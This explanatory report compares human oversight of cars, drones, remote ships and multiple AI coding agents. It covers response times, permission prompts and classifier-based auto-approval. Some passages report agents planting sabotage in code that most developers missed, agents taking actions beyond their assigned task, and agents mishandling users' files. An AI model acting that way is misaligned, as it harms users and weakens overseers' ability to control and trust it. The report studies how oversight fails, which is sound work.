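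Sound and vibration are better for getting attention than for conveying time. A driver looking at a phone won't see a visual countdown, so the car has to pair it with a sound. The regulation already encourages this by requiring two signals. A voice could announce "thirty seconds" and then "ten", though it might talk over a passenger. The regulation also lets a car give takeover warnings priority over its other warnings, so a low-washer-fluid chime need not interrupt a spoken countdown. The manufacturer must declare how it ranks the warnings.

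## Drone collision alerts and ship takeovers from a control room

A driver who gets a takeover request can look up and see the road, but someone who flies a drone or oversees a ship from a control room sees only what the sensors pick up, and the machine may respond slowly to their commands. The alert therefore has to leave enough time for the person to react, consult anyone they must, and for the machine to respond. Aviation engineers have calculated this total time for drones that share the sky with other aircraft.

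### What counts as too close

A pilot on board must look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, and US flight rules leave the distance to the pilot's judgement. A remote pilot has no window, so a detect-and-avoid system finds the other aircraft with sensors and warns the pilot. Its software needs the distance in numbers. RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, supplies them in its standard DO-365. Two aircraft have lost well clear when all of these are true:

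- Their heights differ by less than 450 feet (137 metres).
- On their present courses, they would pass within 0.66 nautical miles (1.2 km) of each other.
- Their modified tau, which is roughly the number of seconds until they meet, is 35 or less.

For two aircraft that fly straight at each other, with distances in kilometres and speed in kilometres per second, the formula is:

**modified tau = (distance² − 1.2²) ÷ (distance × closing speed)**

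The subtraction makes the count reach zero when the aircraft are 1.2 km apart. Without it, two aircraft that are already close but converging slowly would seem to have plenty of time.

If a drone and an aeroplane approach head-on at the same height, each at 150 knots (278 km/h), they lose well clear when they are 5.7 km apart, about 37 seconds before they would collide. A pilot who acts a few seconds too late to stay well clear has therefore lost a safety margin but has not yet had a near miss.

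The alerts count down to that loss, not to the collision:

| Alert | Seconds before loss of well clear | Spoken words | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 55 | "Traffic, Monitor" | Watches an aircraft that should pass safely above or below |
| Corrective (yellow) | 55 | "Traffic, Avoid" | Agrees a manoeuvre with air traffic control, then carries it out |
| Warning (red) | 25 | "Traffic, Maneuver Now", twice | Manoeuvres at once and tells the controller afterwards |

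An earlier NASA design started the corrective alert at 75 seconds. The system uses colour instead of a countdown to show the time left, and it also colours the compass headings and altitudes on the pilot's display. A yellow heading would lead to a loss of well clear in 25 to 55 seconds, a red one would do so sooner, and an uncoloured one is safe. The same display shows the pilot how urgent the conflict is and how to avoid it.

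### A timeline for one conflict

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues at NASA, gives average response times from an earlier simulation in which each pilot flew one drone. Pilots sent their first avoiding manoeuvre 18 seconds after a yellow alert and 10 seconds after a red one. They probably took longer after yellow alerts partly because they talked to the controller and partly because they felt less hurried, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

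The table applies those times to the head-on example. It assumes that the drone turns at three degrees a second, a standard rate in aviation, and that the aeroplane takes no evasive action.

| Seconds before loss of well clear | Distance apart | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14.2 km | The yellow alert sounds. The pilot picks a heading and calls the controller. |
| 37 | 11.4 km | The average pilot sends the new heading. |
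| 33 | 10.8 km | The drone has turned 13 degrees, and the two will now pass far enough apart. |
| 25 | 9.5 km | If the pilot has done nothing, the red alert sounds. |
| 15 | 8.0 km | The average pilot sends a new heading. |
| 8 | 6.9 km | The drone has turned 20 degrees, and the conflict is over. |
| 0 | 5.7 km | If the drone has not turned, the two lose well clear. |
| 37 seconds later | 0 km | They collide. |

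In this example, the drone must start to turn about eight seconds before the loss of well clear, so the pilot has 47 seconds to respond after a yellow alert and 17 after a red one. The average response to a red alert takes about 10 seconds, which leaves seven, minus any delay from the radio link and the start of the turn. Among drivers, the slowest one in 100 took at least twice the average, and a remote pilot who took twice the average, 20 seconds, would be too late. A red alert gives a pilot who missed a yellow one a second chance to respond, but an aircraft that turns suddenly towards the drone can set off a red alert with no yellow one before it.

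Limited sensor range can also shorten the pilot's warning. In NASA's simulation, the drone could detect aircraft up to 15 nautical miles (28 km) away if they broadcast their position, but its radar detected the others only within 8 nautical miles (15 km). In the head-on example, radar would detect the aeroplane about four seconds before the yellow alert was due. If the two aircraft closed at 400 knots (741 km/h) instead of 300, radar would detect the aeroplane only 36 seconds before they lost well clear, and the pilot would lose 19 of the 55 seconds of warning.

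The preventive alert takes up attention but requires no manoeuvre. Under US certification rules for airliners, an alert that needs no action would be an advisory, the lowest level, but a later edition of DO-365 makes the preventive alert a caution. Williams, Mofle and Choi tested both levels in *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* and found no difference in how quickly pilots manoeuvred or how often they lost well clear. This supports the refinery engineers' rule that an alarm should require a response, which matters more when one pilot receives such alerts from five drones.

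### One pilot with three or five drones

DO-365 assumed that each pilot had one aircraft. Monk and colleagues tested what happens when the same alerts come from several. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots, with an average of 1,701 hours of unmanned flight, each flew three 40-minute simulations over northern California. One simulation had a single drone, one had three and one had five, all modelled on the Reaper, a large military aircraft. The pilots sent the drones to circle over marked areas for four or five minutes at a time, timed each visit with an on-screen stopwatch, and twice had to search a camera image for an object such as a crashed aircraft. Six times in each run, another aircraft came onto a course that would break well clear unless the pilot acted.

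The map showed the traffic around one drone at a time. Each of the others had a small panel with its speed, height and alert status. When one of those drones had a conflict, the pilot heard an alert, saw the drone's panel change and had to click on it before steering.

| Average per run | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Visits per drone | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
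| Extra circling after each visit was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding an aircraft | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Losses of well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

Pilots kept the drones apart from other traffic nearly as well with five as with one. Of the three losses of separation, one came from a slow response to a red alert with five drones, and the other two happened because the pilot sent the drone back to its route too soon. The true rates are uncertain because the samples were small. Two losses in 89 conflicts are compatible with a true rate of about 7%, and none in 86 with a rate above 3%. The simulation can therefore rule out a collapse in safety, but not a doubling of the risk.

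The pilots' other work suffered. With five drones, a four- or five-minute visit ran over by more than three and a half minutes because the pilot did not notice that it had finished. Monk and colleagues conclude that extra drones delayed the actions that no alert prompted. Similarly, operators in the earlier fan-out experiments forgot about drones that were circling and waiting.

The time off course has the same cause. Screen recordings showed that pilots turned to another drone while the first was still avoiding traffic, and then had to remember to return the first to its route. The system sounded an alarm when a conflict began but not when it ended. A "clear of conflict" message would qualify as an alert under the refinery rule, because the pilot has to respond by restoring the route. Automating the return would remove this step, but the software would need to find a path free of conflicts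 and allow for the controller's approval.

### Two alerts at once

Average response times rose from 12 seconds with one drone to 15 with three or five. Most of that rise came from one kind of event, in which two drones got yellow alerts at the same moment. These are the average response times in seconds:

| | Drone on the map | Another drone |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, pilot has 1 drone | 12.7 | |
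| One alert, pilot has 3 drones | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| One alert, pilot has 5 drones | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| Two alerts, pilot has 3 drones | 17.2 | 30.5 |
| Two alerts, pilot has 5 drones | 17.0 | 28.1 |

Having to click on another drone delayed pilots by two or three seconds, and having to deal with another drone first delayed them by about 13 more. Pilots usually finished with the drone on the map before they turned to the other, and some did not know about the second conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again. The red alert comes 30 seconds after the yellow one, almost exactly when the average pilot responded to the second drone. In some cases pilots who had missed the yellow alert responded to the red one, which was possible only because the yellow alert had started early.

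NASA did not test three simultaneous alerts, or two simultaneous red ones, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If each further drone takes the pilot another 12 seconds, responses to simultaneous yellow alerts would come at about 17, 29, 41 and 53 seconds. In the head-on example the pilot has 47 seconds, enough for three drones. Responses to simultaneous red alerts would come at about 10 and 22 seconds, and the pilot has 17, enough for only one. Pilots would probably hurry more under red alerts and contact the controller later, so the second drone might get its answer in time, but with no time to spare.

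This estimate leaves out the number of drones the pilot supervises, which affects how often two conflicts coincide. If conflicts arise independently, that frequency rises with the number of pairs of drones, which is three for a pilot with three drones and ten for a pilot with five. Drones that fly close together or follow each other along one route will have conflicts at the same time more often than independence would predict, since a single aeroplane can cross all their paths.

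The pilots probably did better in the simulation than they would in real operations. Six conflicts in 40 minutes kept them expecting the next one, and no conflict occurred while they were searching the camera picture, when they would have been paying least attention to the map. The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three drones at most. Around 70% would have accepted automatic avoidance for threats that need immediate action. They also wanted more distinct sounds for simultaneous conflicts, and a map that moved to the endangered drone automatically. Moving the map automatically would save the click, but the software would have to choose which drone to show if two alerts sounded together, and moving the map during a manoeuvre could cause the error it was meant to prevent.

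### The US rule for drones beyond sight

The United States has no settled general limit on how many drones one person may oversee beyond visual line of sight, meaning where the pilot cannot see them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits such flights mainly through waivers and exemptions. It plans to replace that system with a set of rules called Part 108, which it proposed on 7 August 2025. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory office for review on 10 July 2026, and *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that its substance was not yet public. The rules were still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline Congress had set, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

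Under the FAA's proposal for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), lower-risk operators with a limited fleet would need a permit, and those with larger fleets or heavier aircraft would need a certificate, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. The FAA would evaluate case by case any plan to fly several drones, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

It is less clear how many drones one person could supervise under the FAA's proposed rule. According to an industry panel reported in Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet in some cases, such as when the system has passed a specific validation check or the operator has a designated flight coordinator. In others, one supervisor could monitor only one drone, even if it flew itself. The panel called this arbitrary, since utilities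 and public safety agencies already run hundreds of drones from central control rooms under waivers. The panellists speak for companies that want fewer restrictions, and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

The NASA results suggest that a fixed ratio of drones to pilots, though easy to enforce, measures the wrong thing. Pilots supervising five drones responded to a single conflict in 12 to 16 seconds, but took nearly 30 seconds to respond to the second of two. A regulator could instead ask an operator to show how often alerts would coincide on its routes and what each drone does if the pilot responds late. Drones that avoid traffic without help would justify giving each pilot a large fleet. Monk and colleagues studied medium and large aircraft in contact with air traffic control, so their response times do not apply directly to delivery drones.

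The proposal also affects whether a supervisor gets any warning. In certain conditions, it would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. A drone's system can detect such an aircraft only with its own sensors, and panellists told Zoldi that the radar, cameras or microphones needed are impractical for most small drones. The supervisor may therefore get no alert, and only the crewed aircraft's pilot could prevent a collision, by spotting a small drone from the cockpit. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

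### Ship operators with 20 or 60 seconds

A ship's operator on shore has a similar job with a slower machine. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ships and step in when something went wrong. The experiment varied five things:

| What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
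| Background | Gamers or ship navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall |
| Quiet monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships per person | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support software | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

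Each person intervened twice. In the first event, which Veitch and colleagues call a handover, the automation detected the problem and passed control to the operator. In the second, the takeover, the operator had to detect the problem without the automation's help and take control. The takeover therefore tests a case that most experiments on alerts leave out, in which a person needs to intervene but gets no alert. Because everyone had the handover first, any difference between the two events could also come from practice or from expecting trouble the second time.

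The finding on gamers matters to companies that will have to recruit operators, but the evidence for it is limited. If half of the 32 people were gamers, the experiment compared two groups of 16, enough to reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation. It could easily have missed a smaller advantage for navigators. We can also infer little from half an hour of quiet about how operators would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift.

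At 12 knots (22 km/h), a large ship travels about 120 metres in 20 seconds, less than the length of many cargo vessels, and about 370 metres in a minute, so an operator who takes control that late can do little to change where it goes. The drone calculation also applies to ships, but a ship's manoeuvre takes minutes instead of eight seconds, so the alert has to start minutes earlier. Results for 20 and 60 seconds apply best to small, agile vessels, or to what remains of a longer warning after the operator has missed its beginning.

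Longer warnings would let one person handle more ships. Suppose that each takeover needs three minutes of attention. If three ships sent alerts at the same time, one person could handle all of them with ten minutes' warning, but only one with four minutes' warning. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, use expert knowledge to study how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship. That is a sensible start where there are no crews to measure, but experts will tend to describe a competent, attentive operator, and designers have to plan for slower ones.

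Plans for shore control have gone beyond three ships per person. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships, envisaged one operator for six. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships by 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032. The IMO's principles keep a human master responsible even for a fully autonomous ship, but the master may work ashore and oversee more than one ship. The master must have the means to intervene when necessary. That requirement does not specify how many seconds of warning a control-room alert must give, or the order in which alerts from several ships should appear. A ship with a working control link could therefore meet the requirement even if its alerts came too late for anyone to use the link.

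### Varying the machines and the seconds together

Few experiments vary both the number of machines and the time available to respond. Driver studies vary the time but use a single car, and fan-out experiments vary the number of machines but seldom give each call its own deadline. The two variables interact. Someone who needs 15 seconds per call can answer four simultaneous calls within a minute but only one within 20 seconds, so a supervisor who can handle a given number of machines with one time limit may fail with a shorter one.

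Veitch and colleagues varied both on purpose. Monk and colleagues did so in effect, because a third of their conflicts began with a red alert. These are the average response times:

| First alert | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, 55 seconds | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
| Red, 25 seconds | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |

With five drones, the response took 35% of the available time after a yellow alert and 45% after a red one. The differences between one, three and five drones were small enough to be due to chance. The table also cannot isolate the effect of warning time, because a red alert differs from a yellow one in colour and wording and lets the pilot act before calling the controller.

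The ship experiment has a different limit, in that it is less precise about how factors interact. It tested five factors with two values each, which gives 32 combinations, one per participant. This is an efficient way to find out which factors matter. But to learn whether three ships hurt performance more with 20 seconds than with 60, researchers have to compare the differences between four groups of eight people. The margin of error on that comparison is twice as large as on the effect of ships alone, so they would need about 128 people to measure it as precisely.

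Experiments like these can show which step causes a delay and whether a redesigned screen shortens it. In NASA's, for example, the second of two alerts had to wait for the first. They are much worse at measuring how often someone will respond too late. To be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of responses come too late, researchers need about 300 alerts with no late responses for each combination of number of machines and warning time. At NASA's rate of six conflicts in 40 minutes, that takes a feasible 33 hours of simulation per combination. But people who get an alert every seven minutes are ready for it, and at one alert per shift, the same evidence would take 300 shifts.

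### Monitoring a car or a drone

Another question is whether results for one kind of machine carry over to another. In the October 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues, which found lower awareness and higher workload with a drone than with a car, the same people monitored both and had no time limit for their answers. Their awareness ratings came from ten questions, which the score combines as follows, using the average answer for each group of questions:

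**awareness = 3 × understanding + 4 × attention supplied − 3 × demand**

Demand is how complex and changeable the situation felt. When people used only the screens, the awareness score fell from 21.3 with the car to 16.0 with the drone. Greater demand lowered the score by 5.6 points, which is more than the whole fall. Poorer understanding lowered it by another 2.1, and the extra attention people gave the drone raised it by 2.4. Demand also rose and fell with workload in every condition, so the lower awareness and higher workload with the drone are largely the same finding measured twice.

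In another condition, the screens were off and participants had only the vibrating vest to locate hazards. With the drone, they rated their awareness at 21.5, the same as with the vest and screens together and above the 16.0 for screens alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for hazard awareness. The task may instead have felt simpler, because a few taps on the back are easier to follow than four camera feeds. More than half of the gain in the rating came from lower demand. Participants with blank screens also could not see what they had missed, and the simulated vest never missed a hazard or gave a false alarm.

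Wang and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with comparing the car and the drone. The drone had more neighbours, and the vest used a more complicated code for it. A car at a junction with as many vehicles around it might have been just as demanding. After each run, participants pressed a key when they felt sure, then said how many hazards there had been, where they were and in what order they came. A better test would compare those answers with the simulator's record to see whether the people who felt more aware with blank screens had located more of the hazards.

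## People who supervise several software agents

A software agent that needs permission usually stops, and can often wait overnight without anything going wrong, whereas a ship keeps moving while its operator decides what to do. The agent's user still has to notice that it has stopped, work out what it needs permission to do, and decide which agent to answer first.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. A developer might have one agent fixing a bug, a second writing tests and a third building a web page. Each may request permission to run a command, ask questions about the task and report when it has finished. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several such agents, most often three at once. The interviewees most consistently missed questions and errors, the two events that needed an immediate response. Some watched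 for an animated icon to stop moving, and occasionally found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

### A list of waiting agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a screen called agent view for supervising several agents at once. It is a research preview, so details may change. According to Anthropic's documentation, it lists the user's background sessions (a session is one agent's conversation and work) and groups them by state. Sessions with work to review or a request for the user come first, then those still working, then the completed ones. Each row shows the session's name, its age and a one-line summary written by a small AI model. If the session is waiting for an answer, that line shows its question.

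While the list is open, the software also sends a notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails. Selecting a row opens a preview with the exact question and a line such as "waiting 3m". The rest depends on what the agent needs:

| State | What the agent does meanwhile | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Stays paused | Open the full session to answer. A reply typed in the preview only joins a queue. |
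| Question | Waits. After about an hour the software may shut it down, but it resumes when the answer arrives. | Pick a numbered choice or type an answer in the preview |
| Finished | Nothing | Read the result, then check the work |
| Still working | Carries on | Type a message, which usually waits in the queue, or type "/stop" to halt the agent at once |

The list is ordered by the state of each session. The documentation describes no automatic ranking by how serious a late or wrong answer would be, though developers can pin and move rows by hand. The age in each row counts from the start of the session, so a session that began two hours ago and stopped ten seconds ago looks older than one that began half an hour ago and has waited for 25 minutes.

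Opening a session to grant permission takes longer than pressing a key in the preview. But the agent then posts a short recap of what happened while the developer was away, which serves the same purpose as the change lists that helped people recover from interruptions in drone experiments.

### Whether a list helps

Long and colleagues built a similar dashboard and tested it with 16 developers from their own company. Each developer had 20 minutes for each of two small programming projects, one with the dashboard and one with an ordinary coding assistant. A project consisted of six tasks. These are the averages, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

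| | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were small enough to be due to chance. Developers noticed more but did not feel better able to correct an agent. Similarly, the military drone operators with coloured displays detected faults sooner but did not find their causes faster. The tool also planned which tasks could run side by side, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the list.

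The developers did not have to review code or merge it into a larger project, so the 63% gain in speed was measured without much of the work a supervisor does. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and checking the result takes five. The basic fan-out is 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3. If a faster agent does the same work in five minutes and checking still takes five, the fan-out falls to 2.

People also check agents' work poorly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work, ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. Long and colleagues cite another experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even with an explicit warning on the screen,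 56% accepted the malicious code. A notice that an agent has finished is therefore a poor alert if it only prompts the developer to glance at the work.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. These are the developer's own figures. The low rate for prompts is not enough to show that users review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. The higher rate for plans doesn't necessarily show closer review either, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

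To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

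The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no code or data of their own to lose. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, though people who have clicked through prompts for months may be less careful. Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product and benefits if agents run longer without stopping, so an independent replication would be valuable.

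*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing the risk evidently doesn't make people check more carefully. In the pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away.

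Approval prompts can fail to show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some cases involved both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

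Fatigue cannot fully explain why people approve agent actions that go beyond the assigned task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise one simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the task. Some participants reviewed every action themselves, some saw only the ten that a model passed on to them, and some wrote four standing rules in advance. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which gives the number of participants as 113, the standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of those actions when asked. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so participants may not have recognised that an action exceeded the task, or may not have minded.

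### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of real Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.

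Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how well they watch. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Few of the common reasons involved preventing damage.

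The comparison may also reflect which users stay. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use agents that often may have trusted them more from the start. Following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th would separate this difference from the effect of experience.

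### When waiting is safe

If a developer goes to lunch while an agent waits for permission, the only harm is usually an hour's delay. When three agents are waiting, the developer can start with the request that is quickest to answer or with the agent whose work the others need, because the order affects only the delay. The danger is that the developer will approve requests too quickly to get idle agents working again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time, so a prompt about a file deletion can arrive while they are thinking about something else.

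A working agent may delete a database table four seconds or 40 minutes from now, and the screen can't show a countdown because the agent hasn't chosen the action yet. A developer who wants to prevent the deletion has to be watching, like the ship operators who had to detect a problem without an alert. Agent view is little help because it places working sessions below those that are safely paused. The developer can also easily intervene the wrong way. A message such as "don't touch the customer table", typed into the preview of a working session, joins the queue and doesn't interrupt the agent. From the preview, only "/stop" does that.

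A permission prompt removes the hidden deadline by holding the action until someone answers. Isolating an agent's work also gives the developer more time. Sessions that start in the background normally edit their own copy of the code, and Claude Code instructs them never to merge their changes into the main version, so the developer can throw away bad edits hours later. A separate copy doesn't protect against a sent email or a change to a live database, though. Pausing can also do harm. If an agent stops for permission halfway through updating a shop's website, customers may be unable to buy anything until the developer returns.

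In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified each action in isolation, so the figure does not account for backups that a customer's system may have kept, or for harmless steps that together caused harm.

### Asking every time or only when it matters

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the developer before it ran commands or changed files. Asking each time means software doesn't have to judge which actions are dangerous, which can be hard to tell from a command alone. For example, uploading a company's code is routine if it goes to the company's private store but a leak if it goes to a public site. The developer may also know that the "test" database is the one customers use. People new to agents learn what agents do by reading the prompts.

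Approving every action takes much of a developer's time when several agents are running. Suppose three agents each take 100 actions an hour and each prompt needs five seconds. The developer would answer a prompt every 12 seconds on average and spend 25 minutes of every hour doing it. If agents asked only about irreversible actions, at the 0.8% rate above, there would be two or three prompts an hour, and the developer could spend a minute on each. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also notes that a user who has to approve every action can't start a large task and walk away.

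Auto mode, the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August, has a classifier check each action. When the classifier blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action, so the developer suddenly gets many prompts from an agent that is already having trouble. Cursor, a competitor, reports that its own classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

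The developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that the classifier beats constant approval, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Adding a human reviewer would have helped little in Anthropic's test, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in that test. Too many needless questions would lead users to approve everything again, just as false alarms made the student drone pilots slow to react. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

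An agent can ask for confirmation at selected points in a task, rather than before every step or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, and it took less total time. It saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early. The study did not compare it with a prompt before every step.

Besides being fewer, prompts have to show what is at stake, because even early in a session more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic gives its classifier the current state of the project's files, and a person could use the same information. Instead of showing only the deletion command, a prompt might read: "Deletes 214 files. Two have no other copy. You asked for a change to the login page." Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners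 and surveyed 115, recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone and letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. A developer who refuses one deletion could then rule out all deletions, without having to catch the agent's next attempt.
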